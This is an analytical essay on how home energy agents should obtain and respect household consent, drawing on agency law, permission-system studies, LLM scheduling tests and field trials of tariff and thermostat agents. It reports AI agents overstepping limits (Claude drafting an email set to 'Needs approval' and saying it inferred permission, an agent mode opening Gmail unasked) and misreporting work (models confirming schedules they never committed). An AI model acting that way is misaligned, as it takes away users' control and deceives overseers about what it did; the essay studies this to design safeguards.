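O'Neill's *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) gives a reason for keeping standing permission narrow. People consent to an action under a particular description, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to the action's implications, consequences or more specific aspects. For example, a patient can consent to an operation without thinking they agreed to its likely consequences.

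A low bill also differs as a goal from delivering a parcel, which has a clear end and requires only a few actions. A bill can nearly always be lower, and the cheapest home to run is one with everything switched off. Almost any action can therefore serve the goal, but hardly any particular action is necessary for it.

The freezer shows how much the description matters. One that uses 250 kWh a year costs about 21p a day to run at 30p per kWh. Pausing it for the three most expensive hours of the evening saves less than 3p and is harmless, since a full freezer keeps food frozen for about 48 hours if the door stays shut, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Switching it off for a two-week holiday saves about £2.90 and ruins the food. The description "switching off the freezer to keep the bill down" covers both actions, but a household could easily accept the evening pause and be furious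 about the holiday shutdown.

Suppose the agent lets a baby's room cool from 20 to 17 °C overnight. This is within the 16–20 °C recommended by the Lullaby Trust, a British charity concerned with sudden infant death. The parents may still object that they never agreed to it, and they can be right about that without showing that the room was dangerous. Under the legal rule, a lot depends on what information the agent has, because a reasonable reading takes account of "circumstances of which the agent has notice". An agent that has been told about the baby should read "keep my bill down" as excluding that room, while an agent that has only the device name "Bedroom 2" might reasonably read it as including the room.

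Selling stored power before a storm is the clearest failure. If the household has set a backup reserve, premise 3 lets a vague wish for a lower bill override that specific choice. If the household has never changed the factory setting, the agent can only guess how much power to keep, because people want a lower bill whether they bought the battery to save money or to keep the lights on in an outage.

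A weaker version of premise 3 is still plausible, something like "anyone who agrees to a goal agrees to the means they would expect". But the household's consent then depends entirely on its expectations, which the agent doesn't know. The household can write them down in a standing permission.

### What the permission has to state

Standing permission can't cover everything. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always better. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* likewise starts from the premise that people must understand what they authorise but can't be expected to understand everything about it. A householder needs to know how cold a bedroom may get, but not the compressor's power level at 04:15.

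Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can consent in advance to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty. The consent must cover either a specific act or acts "of a specified type" that could be expected in the ordinary course of the job, and the agent must first disclose the facts that would affect the decision. Consent by type is a useful middle level between approving each act and giving open-ended permission. For a home, a "type" would be an action on a named device within numerical limits.

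*Consent as a compositional act* divides consent into the person who gives it, the thing they consent to, and the recipient. The recipient is easy to forget, but a household that trusts one energy app with its heat pump hasn't agreed to trust every other assistant that later connects to the pump.

A standing permission needs more than an expiry date. In the American Law Institute's text, authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. A human agent would probably work out that a new baby changes the heating plan, but giving software a list of such events is safer.

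Under the same text, revocation takes effect when the other party has notice of it. In a home, the stop command has to reach whatever device holds the schedule, because a charger that has already stored tonight's start time may still start charging after the agent has lost its access. Overlapping permissions can also complicate revocation. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), an access-control system for agents, turns a plain-language grant such as "access to calendar for July" into a formal permission that the user reviews. If two permissions overlap, removing one may leave the other granting the same access, and the user has to keep track of such overlaps.

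Here is a complete permission for an invented home with a baby, a heat pump and a 10 kWh battery:

| Term | What the household agrees to |
|---|---|
| Parties | Both adults give this permission to the home energy agent and to no other app. |
| Devices | The battery and the heat pump's room heating. Not the hot-water tank, and nothing we install later. |
| Actions | Charge the battery from the grid, run the house from it, sell from it, and change heating targets. |
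| Battery limits | Charge at 12p per kWh or less. Sell at 25p or more, up to 3 kWh a day. Never go below 40%. |
| Heating limits | Living room 18–21 °C. Baby's room 18–20 °C, measured in that room. |
| Duration | 1 December to 28 February. Ends early if we change tariff, replace a device or someone moves in. |
| Exceptions | While a wind, snow or ice warning covers our postcode, sell nothing and keep the battery full, at any price. |
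| Revocation | Either of us can say "stop" or press the button. Cancel all stored schedules and every other permission for these devices. Hold the battery's charge and heat the house to 19 °C. |
| Escalation | Ask before 21:00 if no action can meet every limit, if a sensor or price is missing, or if we say something that contradicts these terms. If we don't answer, protect the baby's room first and the battery reserve second. |

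At 02:00 electricity costs 9p per kWh, and the agent proposes to buy 5 kWh for the battery. The device, action, price and date are all within the terms, and there is no weather warning. The agent spends 45p without asking and records the purchase.

At 17:30 the next day, the battery is at 80%, the selling price is 40p and an amber wind warning is in force. The agent proposes to sell 3 kWh for £1.20. The sale is within every numerical limit, since the price is above 25p and the battery would still be at 50%. The exception still blocks it, and the agent doesn't need to ask the household, which has already decided what should happen in this case.

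A third proposal comes at 20:00, with −6 °C forecast. The baby's room is at the far end of the heating circuit and will fall to 17 °C by morning unless the living room reaches 22 °C, which is above the living room's limit. No setting satisfies both rooms' limits, so the agent has to ask the parents. They might accept the warm living room, or they might leave a door open or move the cot, which the agent can't do.

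### From a sentence to an enforced rule

Those terms have no effect until software applies them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, divide the process into specification (what the user can state and how the system stores it), derivation (how the statement becomes the stored rule) and enforcement (what detects a violation when the agent acts). They order the options at each stage from least to most user control. The table's right-hand column applies them to the battery reserve.

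| Stage | Options, from least user control to most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | None; natural language; security labels marking data private or public; a fixed menu; structured rules; arbitrary code | "Keep some power for emergencies", or a field set to 40% |
| Derivation | None; AI predicts the rule from context; AI translates the user's statement; ordinary code translates it; the system uses it exactly as given | A model turns "some power" into 40%, or the user enters 40% |
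| Enforcement | None; left to outside tools; an AI reviewer; AI-written checks for each request; AI-written checks made once from the rule; non-AI code; the user judges each action | A model considers whether a sale seems acceptable, or code refuses any sale below 40% |

How a household states a preference is partly independent of how strictly the preference is enforced. A household can use ordinary words and still get strict enforcement, provided that someone checks the number those words are translated into.

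Michael and Roesner's review covered 21 systems from 2024 to 2026, nearly all of them research proposals. Twelve kept the user's effort low, eleven gave their rules some formal grounding, and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, meaning that the same action always gets the same verdict. None did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed this only between sessions.

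They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Users of these agents mostly had to choose between constant prompts and automatic review they couldn't inspect. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action under a permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex had an optional AI reviewer, but users could turn it on only for all tools at once.

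The most troubling result came from Claude, which created an email draft without asking even though drafting was set to "Needs approval". The log listed the command as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Claude's answer matches premise 3 almost word for word, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. An agent controlling a heat pump under the same setting could treat "make it cosy for tonight" as approval for whatever it did next.

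Simple standing rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval or an AI reviewer in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action, a second had an AI reviewer that referred the doubtful ones to them, and a third first set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money. The third group blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the first group and 54% for the second.

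This was mostly because people didn't decide in advance. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which postpones the decision until a prompt arrives, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan's comparison is imperfect because a late round of recruitment added people only to the rules group, and no real money or data was at stake. The result is still a warning for household agents, whose settings could easily offer the same three options.

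Yan suggests narrower rules that set limits by amount, recipient or purpose. A person can commit to "sell up to 3 kWh above 25p, except in a storm", while "allow selling" is hard to agree to and "never sell" wastes money. No one has tested whether people would write such rules and block more overreach with them.

### Permission predicted from past choices

If people won't write rules, the agent could learn them. Suppose a household has turned the heating down to 18 °C at ten o'clock on forty winter nights. On the forty-first night, may the agent turn it down for them?

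In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, predicting whether a person would let an assistant share a piece of personal data. About 200 people made such decisions in invented scenarios. A language model then predicted each person's further decisions from their history and attitudes and the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but covered only about a quarter of the requests. Of the eight areas tested, accuracy was lowest for smart-home requests, which concerned lighting, at 80.1%.

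These figures make the method look slightly better than it is. Wu and colleagues scored it only on answers of "always share" and "never share", leaving out the cases where people wanted to be asked again, which a household agent most needs to recognise. About 69% of the scored answers were "always", so a program that granted every request would have been right 69% of the time. The predictor was much better at refusing, but it still granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. In a hundred requests with the same mix, it would make about five wrong grants and ten wrong refusals.

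Past choices can also be poor evidence of what people want. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers will wrongly predict that people want to share unnecessary data.

Even if an agent could predict perfectly that someone would say yes, that person would not yet have said it, just as a neighbour who would happily lend a ladder hasn't yet lent it. People sometimes act on such knowledge with friends, and doing so seems harmless for a dishwasher's start time. It is harder to accept in a bedroom, where a baby may have arrived since the last night the agent learned from. O'Neill warns that consent inferred from silence can grow to include anything a person doesn't protest against, and an agent that learns from the absence of complaints would have this fault.

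A prediction is better used as a draft rule. After forty nights the agent can propose "lower the living room to 18 °C at ten until the end of February", and the household can accept, change or refuse it. Yan proposes something similar for repeated approvals. A household could also agree to prediction itself, within limits, so that the agent guesses what temperature the household would like tonight, but only between 18 and 21 °C. A wrong guess would then make the home slightly less comfortable, but within a range the household has agreed to.

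### Thirteen conflicts in a simulated home

Clear limits only help if the model follows them. In July 2026, Jonah and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models do. They gave five models the same tools, a simulated household with a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car, and real half-hourly prices. On 12 ordinary days, models that used structured tool calls nearly always scheduled everything at or close to the lowest possible cost.

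Then they set up 13 scenarios in which the cheap schedule broke a rule or the request was impossible. In four, the cheapest charging window ended after the car's deadline. Two had a 9 kW limit on the appliances' combined power, which would be exceeded if the car charged while either other appliance ran. Three had awkward calendars, such as a night shift. In two, the car couldn't be charged in time, and the right response was to report this. In one, a user's instruction conflicted with a calendar deadline, and in the last, the price tool failed on the first attempt. Each model faced every scenario three times with an ordinary prompt and three times with one stating that hard limits outrank cost, for a total of 78 runs per model.

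| Model | Runs that complied | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | One tight deadline, missed every time |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | The same deadline, and a few others |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | Invented schedules for impossible requests |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | Broke the power limit in every run |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50% | Often scheduled nothing; also invented schedules |

In the scenario that Claude failed, only one start time worked. Claude and Gemini both stated the 06:30 deadline correctly in their explanations, but then scheduled the start half an hour too late. The harm would be small, with at most 3.7 kWh missing from a 44.4 kWh charge, but a person who read the explanation would have had good reason to trust the schedule. Qwen, with the ordinary prompt, was about ten hours late in the same scenario, and the compliance score counts each of these errors equally, as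 one failure.

Stating the priorities in the prompt did not reliably improve compliance. In a tally of the scenario results, compliance rose from 64% to 79% for Qwen but fell from 62% to 38% for Llama. A household that types "never break my limits" into the chat box is relying on the same kind of instruction.

In the ordinary-day tests, some models also announced schedules they had never committed. This happened when they wrote their commands as text for a program to extract. Claude succeeded in only half of those runs, and in 89% of its failures with a single appliance, it issued no command but returned a fluent confirmation. It committed every appliance when it used structured tool calls, so developers can largely avoid this fault by using them. But a household can't see which interface its agent uses, and would discover the fault when it found the laundry unwashed or the car uncharged.

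All five models have newer successors that would probably score higher, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current models would perform in a household. The test also covered only one household, with no battery or heating. The finding that an explanation may not match the command is more durable, and anyone can check for a mismatch without knowing how good the model is.

### What the validator checks

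The validator that Jonah and colleagues recommend checks every committed schedule. Suppose the household wants the car full by 06:30 and the other two appliances run overnight, all within the 9 kW limit. The model replies that everything is set, but it has committed only the car, from 01:00 to 07:00, and the washing machine, from 02:00 to 04:00.

1. The validator reads the committed commands and ignores the reply.
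2. It compares them with the list of requested appliances. The dishwasher is missing.
3. It checks each duration. Six hours for the car and two for the washing machine are correct.
4. It compares finishing times with deadlines. The car is half an hour late.
5. It adds up the power in each half-hour. If $P_a$ is an appliance's power and $u_{a,t}$ is 1 when it is running and 0 when it isn't, the schedule must satisfy

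$$\sum_a P_a\,u_{a,t} \le 9\ \text{kW}$$

for every half-hour $t$. At 02:00 the total is 7.4 + 2.0 = 9.4 kW, which is too high.

6. It applies the standing permission, including price limits, exceptions and the expiry date.
7. It rejects the schedule and returns the reasons. The model can try again, or a conventional optimiser can repair the plan, here by starting the car at 00:30 and running the other two before it. If no valid plan exists, the decision goes to a person.

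The weak points are the list in step 2 and the deadline in step 4. If the model produced them by interpreting a sentence, the validator checks the schedule against the model's own interpretation. *Janus* (2026) shows the same problem in lending. In its tests, a model approved six loans outside its mandate, and the validator refused all six. When a stand-in that approved everything replaced the model, the validator again refused every loan declared to be over the limit, but it paid seven because their declarations understated the amount requested. A home system can reduce this risk by having ordinary code copy the departure time from the calendar, and by showing the household the stored limits when it sets them.

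This kind of check cannot establish that the limits are what the household wants. If the model has stored a wrong temperature, as Michelon and colleagues' models sometimes did, the validator will still enforce it. Jonah and colleagues found a subtler problem with solar panels. On sunny days, taking solar output into account increased the share of it that the home used itself, but also raised the bill by about 15p a day, because the midday grid price was sometimes negative. A family that said "make the most of our panels" might want to use more of their solar power or to have the lower bill, and both schedules are valid.

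### When a new instruction contradicts an old limit

Jonah and colleagues' instruction-conflict scenario involves the same uncertainty. The user asks for overnight charging, but following that instruction would mean missing a 05:30 departure on the calendar. Meeting the departure counted as success, and following the instruction counted as failure. Claude met the departure in all six runs. GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction in all six and scored zero.

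There is a good case for this scoring. The user has probably forgotten the early start, and would be more upset by a half-charged car at half past five than by an agent that charged it sooner than they said. The legal rule about reasonable readings also supports it, since the agent has notice of the appointment. In half of the runs, the prompt had also told the models that hard limits come first, so GPT-4o-mini disobeyed one instruction to follow another.

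On the other side, only the user's sentence was an instruction to the agent. The calendar entry might be out of date, or the trip might be by train. El Makroum and colleagues' system also takes its deadline from the calendar, so this is a likely source of error in practice. The American Law Institute's text requires an agent to comply with the principal's lawful instructions, and a principal can withdraw earlier authority by telling the agent. An agent that sets aside what a user has just said because of an old calendar entry takes away the user's ability to change their mind.

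If the scoring had counted following the user as success, Claude's overall compliance would have fallen from 92% to 85%, and GPT-4o-mini's would have risen from 65% to 73%. The scoring is a reasonable test of whether a model notices a deadline, but it shows little about whether the model had permission to ignore the user. The agent had tools for scheduling and for reporting an impossible request, but none for asking the user what they meant.

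The agent doesn't always need to ask when a new instruction seems to conflict with a standing limit. It should first look for a schedule that satisfies both, since "overnight" may leave room to finish by 05:30. If the new instruction only narrows what the agent may do, such as "stop" or "don't sell anything tonight", the agent should obey at once, because during a delay it could do what the person has just forbidden. If the person mentions the limit, as in "I know I'm off at half five, just use the cheap hours", they have already resolved the conflict. But a passing remark in a chat shouldn't be enough to lift limits that guard against frost or protect a baby.

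If both instructions can't be met, the person shows no sign of having remembered the limit, and someone is awake to answer, the agent should ask and give the figures: "You leave at 05:30. Charging from 00:30 will leave the car 7.4 kWh short. Starting an hour earlier costs £1.48 more. Which would you like?" (The £1.48 assumes 30p per kWh before 00:30 and 10p after.) If nobody replies, starting early is the better default, since £1.48 is much less than the price of a taxi. If the two instructions came from different residents, the agent also has to know whose answer counts.

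If a person agrees to a partly charged car one night, the agent should apply that answer only to that night. Someone who accepts a partial charge on Tuesday because the trip is short may need a full one on Wednesday. Michael and Roesner found two systems that turned such one-time choices into lasting policy and gave users no way to prevent or undo it.

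## What households did when an energy agent asked

An agent can pass a decision to a person only if that person sees the question, understands it and answers in time. Before language models were common, researchers studied this with Tariff Agent, a British prototype that proposed changes to a household's electricity tariff by text message. *Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015) reports two trials of the prototype with a total of 22 people in their own homes.

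### A new tariff every day

Switching tariff in Britain took about 17 days at the time, so the researchers invented a market in which households could switch daily, with each change taking effect the next day. A clamp on the mains cable measured how much electricity each home used. Participants started with a budget of £30 in the first trial and £80 in the second, and each day the software deducted what their electricity would have cost on the tariff they had chosen. They received whatever remained as a shopping voucher. Their actual tariffs and bills stayed the same, so a bad choice could only reduce the voucher.

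Participants could move between three settings at any time:

- **Suggest.** If the software predicted that another tariff would be cheapest tomorrow, it sent a text, and the tariff changed only if the person replied "Yes".
- **Switch and notify.** The software changed the tariff and sent a text saying so. To choose a different one by hand, the person had to visit the website and go back to the first setting.
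- **Switch silently.** The software changed the tariff and sent no text about it.

Under the first setting, the agent asks for approval. Under the other two it relies on standing permission, and only the second gives notice. Everyone received a daily text with the previous day's tariff and its cost, so a person on the third setting would still have learned of a switch, but only after a day on the new tariff.

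All participants started on the "suggest" setting. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (*Managing Energy Tariffs with Agents*) chose this default because it demanded the most from participants, and they wanted to see whether people would switch to something easier.

The choice of tariff was hard on purpose. In the first trial, a standard tariff charged 15p per kWh, and three others depended on the wind. Each of these had a low price for the electricity that wind could cover that day and a high price for the rest: 3p and 23p, 8p and 18p, or 10p and 16p. If wind covers a share $w$ of what the household uses, the average prices in pence are

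$$23-20w,\qquad 18-10w,\qquad 16-6w.$$

The three wind tariffs all average 13p per kWh when wind covers exactly half of a household's use. The riskiest tariff is cheapest when wind covers more than half, the mildest is cheapest between a sixth and a half, and the standard tariff is cheapest below a sixth. A household using 10 kWh would pay 70p on the riskiest tariff if wind covered 8 kWh and £1.90 if it covered only 2 kWh, compared with £1.50 on the standard tariff.

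Choosing well therefore meant forecasting both the wind and the household's consumption. The researchers wanted the software to do this imperfectly so they could see how people reacted to mistakes. It used real wind forecasts, scaled so that the supply sometimes covered a household's needs and sometimes fell short. For consumption, it repeated the total from the last complete day, so on Tuesday it used Monday's total as the forecast for Wednesday. A few loads of washing on Monday could lead to the wrong tariff on Wednesday unless someone corrected the forecast on the website.

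### Acceptance by text and on the website

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 12 |
| Length | 14 days | 42 days |
| Proposals sent by text | 15 | 139 |
| Accepted by text | 10 | 38%, or about 53 |
| Tariff changes made on the website | 20 | 59, of which 49 followed the agent's suggestion |
| People who tried "switch and notify" | 5 | 4 |
| People who tried "switch silently" | 0 | 0 |

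*A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2014) reports that eight people received a total of 15 proposals in the first trial. They answered ten with "Yes" and left five unanswered. The text asked for a "Yes" and offered no way to say no, so a deliberate refusal looked the same in the records as an unseen message.

The acceptance rate by text fell from two-thirds in the first trial to 38% in the second, but the second figure understates how often people took the agent's advice. They also chose the suggested tariff on the website 49 times early in the day, before the software had sent a text. With these included, the acceptance rate was 54%, or about 102 of 188 suggestions. One man without a mobile phone made 17 of the 59 website changes, but the rate is still about half without him.

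Fatigue with the texts is a plausible reason for the fall, but the trials don't confirm it. People in the second trial received about 14 proposals each, compared with two in the first, and their visits to the website dropped sharply after the first week. However, a single rate for six weeks can't show whether people tired of the texts. The first rate was based on only fifteen proposals, and would have been 47% if three more of them had gone unanswered. The second trial also had different participants and eight different tariffs, each with a daily charge and a price per kWh but no wind.

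In the second trial, the agent predicted the best tariff correctly 65% of the time on average, and people ended up on the best tariff 61% of the time. These figures don't cleanly compare people with the agent, because the 61% includes tariffs the agent chose for people who had delegated the decision, and people's corrections to forecasts helped the agent reach 65%. The difference is also less than two days in 42, and a wrong tariff might have cost only a few pence more than the right one.

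The case for asking depends on how well people check proposals, and the comparison gives some evidence about that. About a third of the agent's predictions were wrong. If participants had been good at spotting those, their own choices might have beaten the agent's, but their choices did no better. They may have caught some bad proposals and lost the benefit by missing texts about good ones. Any future trial should report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong proposals, which would settle this.

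In the second trial, at least 38% of the texts reached a person who read them and made a decision. The true figure could be much higher, because people who read a text and decided against the request sent nothing.

### What the choice of setting shows

In the first trial, five people tried "switch and notify", for 29 of a possible 140 days in total, and two of them later went back to "suggest". They stayed interested in the decision after delegating it, and four of the five made 21 of the trial's 26 corrections to the consumption forecast. One of them lowered her forecast before a weekend away but left the software to pick the tariff. She was supplying information the software couldn't get by itself, which takes less work than approving each switch and is arguably a better use of her knowledge.

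None of the 22 participants in the two trials chose silent switching. Even a random sample of that size would have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing a preference that one person in eight holds, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, email lists and word of mouth, half of the first group belonged to the university, and nearly all participants had an above-average education. Silent switching also offered them very little, because it removed only a text that took a few seconds to read. Its unpopularity is good evidence that people like being notified when it takes little effort, and weaker evidence that they distrust automation.

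The default makes the other choices hard to interpret too. Thirteen of the 22 participants never left the default setting, in which the agent asked for their approval. Some gave reasons in the interviews, such as liking to control what they spent, but they might have given equally good reasons for staying on "switch and notify" if the trial had started them there. Starting half the participants on each setting would have separated preference from inertia.

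Nine people let software change their tariff without asking them. The tariffs in the trial lasted a day and had no exit fees, so the decision had consequences more like those of choosing when to charge a car than of signing a year-long contract. This result does not necessarily conflict with the rule that an agent should always ask the account holder before changing tariff, because the trials are evidence only about small, repeated choices that people can reverse the next day.

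### Why people didn't say yes

The interviews suggest several reasons for an unanswered proposal, and an agent would need to respond to each differently.

Some people hadn't refused anything but didn't see the message in time, or didn't receive it in a useful form. The man without a mobile phone heard his texts through a speech service on his landline, and said an email would have been clearer. A master's student sometimes saw a notification only after the nine o'clock deadline for changing tariff, and then put off her laundry to suit the tariff she was stuck with. An earlier text would have let her change the tariff instead.

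Others disagreed with the proposal, sometimes for reasons other than doubt about the forecast. Three people in the first trial stayed on the fixed price throughout, mainly because they didn't want the wind to affect what they paid. A lawyer favoured the wind tariffs partly because she thought they were better for the environment. The software minimised predicted cost, while these people also wanted certainty or cleaner power. The researchers removed wind from the second trial because such views had led people to ignore suggestions, which is reasonable in an experiment about automation. In a real home, an agent that keeps getting such refusals should find out what the person wants, because a better forecast won't change their mind.

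A law student rejected the agent's suggestion to take the fixed tariff, lost money, and concluded that he should trust the system. One day's result is weak evidence for that, because the agent was often wrong.

Effort is a less certain explanation for why people ignored texts, since replying "Yes" takes a few seconds. When they complained about effort, they meant correcting the forecast. A software consultant thought the agent was right every other day, that he would make the same mistakes himself, and that logging in daily wasn't worth it. He had already moved to "switch and notify". More prompts would give someone like him more to do without adding much judgement to the decisions.

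### Being told, and taking the blame

People who delegated still wanted to hear about each change. A manager who let the software switch for her said that with a text "I know and I feel in control". Another participant said she wanted to know if something changed. Nobody in either trial found the messages intrusive. Some people in the first trial thought they would want weekly reports if the trial lasted longer, so the second version offered that option. All 12 participants kept the daily reports. However, daily reports were again the default and these were different people, so the result does not establish that households would want a text every day for years.

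People in the second trial mostly blamed themselves when the agent chose the wrong tariff. An estate manager said the mistake was hers because she hadn't told the system about something that would change her consumption. A media production manager said it was "always my fault" and that he had started trusting the machine more than himself. Alan and colleagues think people felt responsible because they could adjust the agent's autonomy and correct its forecasts at any time. They contrast this with earlier research in which people delegated to software partly to shift the blame.

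Their explanation is plausible, but the trials could not test it because they had no comparison group using an agent with fixed settings. Some of the self-blame also came from a misunderstanding. The estate manager thought the agent was learning her habits and becoming more accurate, but it only repeated an earlier day's total. A user who apologises for software's crude forecast has probably not understood what they agreed to. Self-blame could also benefit a company, since customers who think every mistake is their own don't complain.

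People may also have been forgiving because the average voucher in the second trial was worth only about £43 and a university ran the system. When the researchers asked who should own a real one, many participants preferred the government or an independent body, and nobody said it didn't matter. Households might be quicker to suspect an agent run by their electricity supplier. One participant said he wouldn't worry about a bad suggestion as long as he got a message straight away saying it had been wrong, a condition any agent could meet.

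### Booking the laundry

Households don't have to think about a tariff once they have chosen it, but they do have to fit laundry around the rest of their day. *Doing the Laundry with Agents* (Costanza, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which ten households used Agent B for at least a month. The price of electricity changed every 15 minutes with the wind and national demand. Participants booked washes on a calendar coloured from green to red by price, and the agent charged an imaginary battery when electricity was cheap so that it would be ready for the washes. As in the tariff trials, participants had a budget, here £50, and kept whatever was left.

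Participants booked 77% of their washes, on average about 26 hours ahead. If the price of a booked wash rose by more than a set amount, the agent sent an alert with a cheaper time. Some alerts let people accept the new time by replying "GO", but nobody did. Some people moved the wash after an alert, but they opened the calendar and picked the new time themselves. One student wanted to see for himself which slot was cheaper, though he thought he would have let the planner choose if the trial had lasted longer. A count of replies would miss the washes people moved themselves, just as the texts alone understated how often people accepted Tariff Agent's suggestions.

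The same people left the battery to the agent. It decided every 15 minutes whether to charge, without asking, and most participants hardly knew this. They thought of a booking as a way to organise their laundry, not as an instruction about when to buy electricity. This division of labour is sensible, because the time of a wash determines when somebody has to be there to hang it up, while the battery affected only the cost. But participants didn't give informed consent to the charging, and with a real battery there would have been more to tell them, such as how charging wears the battery and how much is held in reserve for a power cut.

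Prices also put pressure on people who were free to ignore them. One mother, who did the washing for a family of three, left some curtains unwashed on a fine drying day because the slot was expensive. She said the system created more work, and that with a family she couldn't plan exactly when to wash. Another participant, who worked from home and usually washed whenever the sun was out, found it hard to book far enough ahead. Both were fitting their household to the agent's calendar for small savings.

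### Advice from a washing machine

*Conversations with my Washing Machine* (Bourgeois, van der Linden and colleagues, 2014) describes an eight-month study of 18 British households with solar panels. The researchers tried four ways to help people wash when the sun was shining: emails every few days about past washes and the coming week's sunshine, a text after each wash, a text in advance suggesting the best two hours, and a tablet beside the machine that could start it automatically.

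Households hardly reacted to the emails. Over five months, the system sent 583 texts after washes and received five replies, all from two households that thought a message was wrong. Some people enjoyed being congratulated for using their own solar power. Others felt guilty, or pointed out that the advice had come too late to use. One woman had deliberately given the sunniest hours to the dishwasher and was irritated to receive a text criticising her for that choice.

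Six households received 182 texts in advance. They found these more useful but didn't always follow them. Bourgeois and colleagues report no acceptance rate to compare with Tariff Agent's, but their interviews add to the list of reasons for ignoring a proposal:

- The text went to the wrong person. Households had usually nominated whoever was most interested in energy, who was often not the one who did the washing. Some later asked the researchers to change the number or add another.
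- It came at the wrong time of day. Several people who had chosen to get it the evening before found that they needed it in the morning.
- The suggested time clashed with another appliance. Participants avoided running several large loads at once, and the system planned only the washing machine.
- It saved very little. Perfect timing of every wash would have saved an average of 50p a month.

With so little money at stake, a household could reasonably ignore any suggestion that took more than a moment's thought. This limits what we can learn from the study about larger loads. Moving one full car charge to cheaper hours can save nearly £9, which is more than a household would save in a year by running every load of laundry at the best time. People might read a text offering that saving more carefully.

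Most people who received the advance texts said they would rather have the machine start itself. One man said, "I want clean clothes by 6 o'clock tonight", and the machine could work out the rest. The tablet, which 17 households used for three months, offered roughly this. A person set an earliest start and a latest finish, then pressed "Best start". This gave the software advance permission to choose a time within those limits, for that load only.

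People often didn't use the tablet as the researchers had intended. The man who had asked for clean clothes by six went back to the machine's delay timer because the tablet kept suggesting times when his heat pump and hot water were running. The texts had caused similar clashes, but people could adapt a text to their own plans. They wanted the tablet to take their other appliances into account and to show how much better the best time was. One participant said he would choose a more convenient hour if the best time was only one percentage point greener. People who say they want automation may therefore mean automation that accounts for what they know about their household, which an agent that controls one appliance can't provide.

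### A thermostat that didn't ask

The Nest thermostat acts on people's past behaviour without asking them. It builds a heating and cooling schedule from the changes they make to the temperature, and it switches to an "away" temperature when its motion sensor detects no movement for about two hours. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed one. Ten of the households also took part in a three-week diary study.

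One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was staying with him and disliked the heat, and the thermostat then treated the change as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. An agent that learns from forty winter nights could make the same mistake, because a record of someone's actions doesn't include their reasons.

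Yang and Newman list nine participants who thought the thermostat learned their settings well enough, many of whom kept regular hours, and eight who thought the learning worked badly. One man erased his whole schedule after a week of playing with the controls, then limited himself to three changes a day so that the thermostat would have less to misinterpret. Others regularly checked the schedule for anything odd, which meant they were still doing the work of approval, but after the thermostat had made its decisions.

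The motion sensor missed a man who was working at home, and the house warmed to about 80 °F (27 °C). He turned the feature off, then walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house, but he still didn't trust the feature enough to turn it back on. A prompt asking "Is anyone home?" might have prevented both problems, but only if he had seen it.

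People's attention also faded. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, spoke to 15 people from nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they had installed the thermostat. Many hadn't looked at the schedule for six months or more, and people in four of the nine households were surprised to learn what the device was doing. One man had pressed "Away" before leaving for the weekend. The button set the temperature to 80 °F, lower than the 85 °F (29 °C) he normally used when he was out, so the air conditioning worked harder in an empty house. A couple believed that their two thermostats were adjusting to their needs, but one thermostat had no schedule.

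These people were satisfied with what they imagined the device was doing. They hadn't complained, and they probably wouldn't have noticed anything wrong if the researchers hadn't asked them to look. Nearly all of the main users in the original study were men, and they were mostly well off and good with technology, so they were better placed than most people to monitor a thermostat.

The follow-up also casts doubt on one of Tariff Agent's more encouraging results. Everyone in the second tariff trial visited the website or answered a text about every two and a half days on average, which Alan and colleagues take as a sign that adjustable autonomy keeps people engaged. But the trial lasted six weeks, with a voucher at the end. One Nest owner, who got no texts or vouchers, lost their excitement in less than two months. A six-week trial is too short to show whether regular proposals would hold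 people's attention for longer or whether people would come to ignore them as they ignored the schedule.

### GPT-4 and thirteen volunteers

All of these systems did narrow tasks, and their users chose from menus or replied with a single word. People can explain to a language model what they want, which should help with some of the disagreements above. For example, someone who dislikes risk could tell the agent once instead of ignoring fifteen texts.

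*Designing Home Automation Routines Using an LLM-Based Chatbot* (Giudici, Padalino and colleagues, 2024) describes GreenIFTTT, an early example that connected GPT-4, now an old model, to a web application for creating household routines, such as starting an appliance at a certain time or when a sensor detects something. Unlike the studies by Michelon and colleagues and by Jung, this one used real people, but the appliances were simulated. The 13 participants, mostly students, each spent about 15 minutes in a laboratory in Milan, where they carried out set tasks on a laptop and filled in questionnaires.

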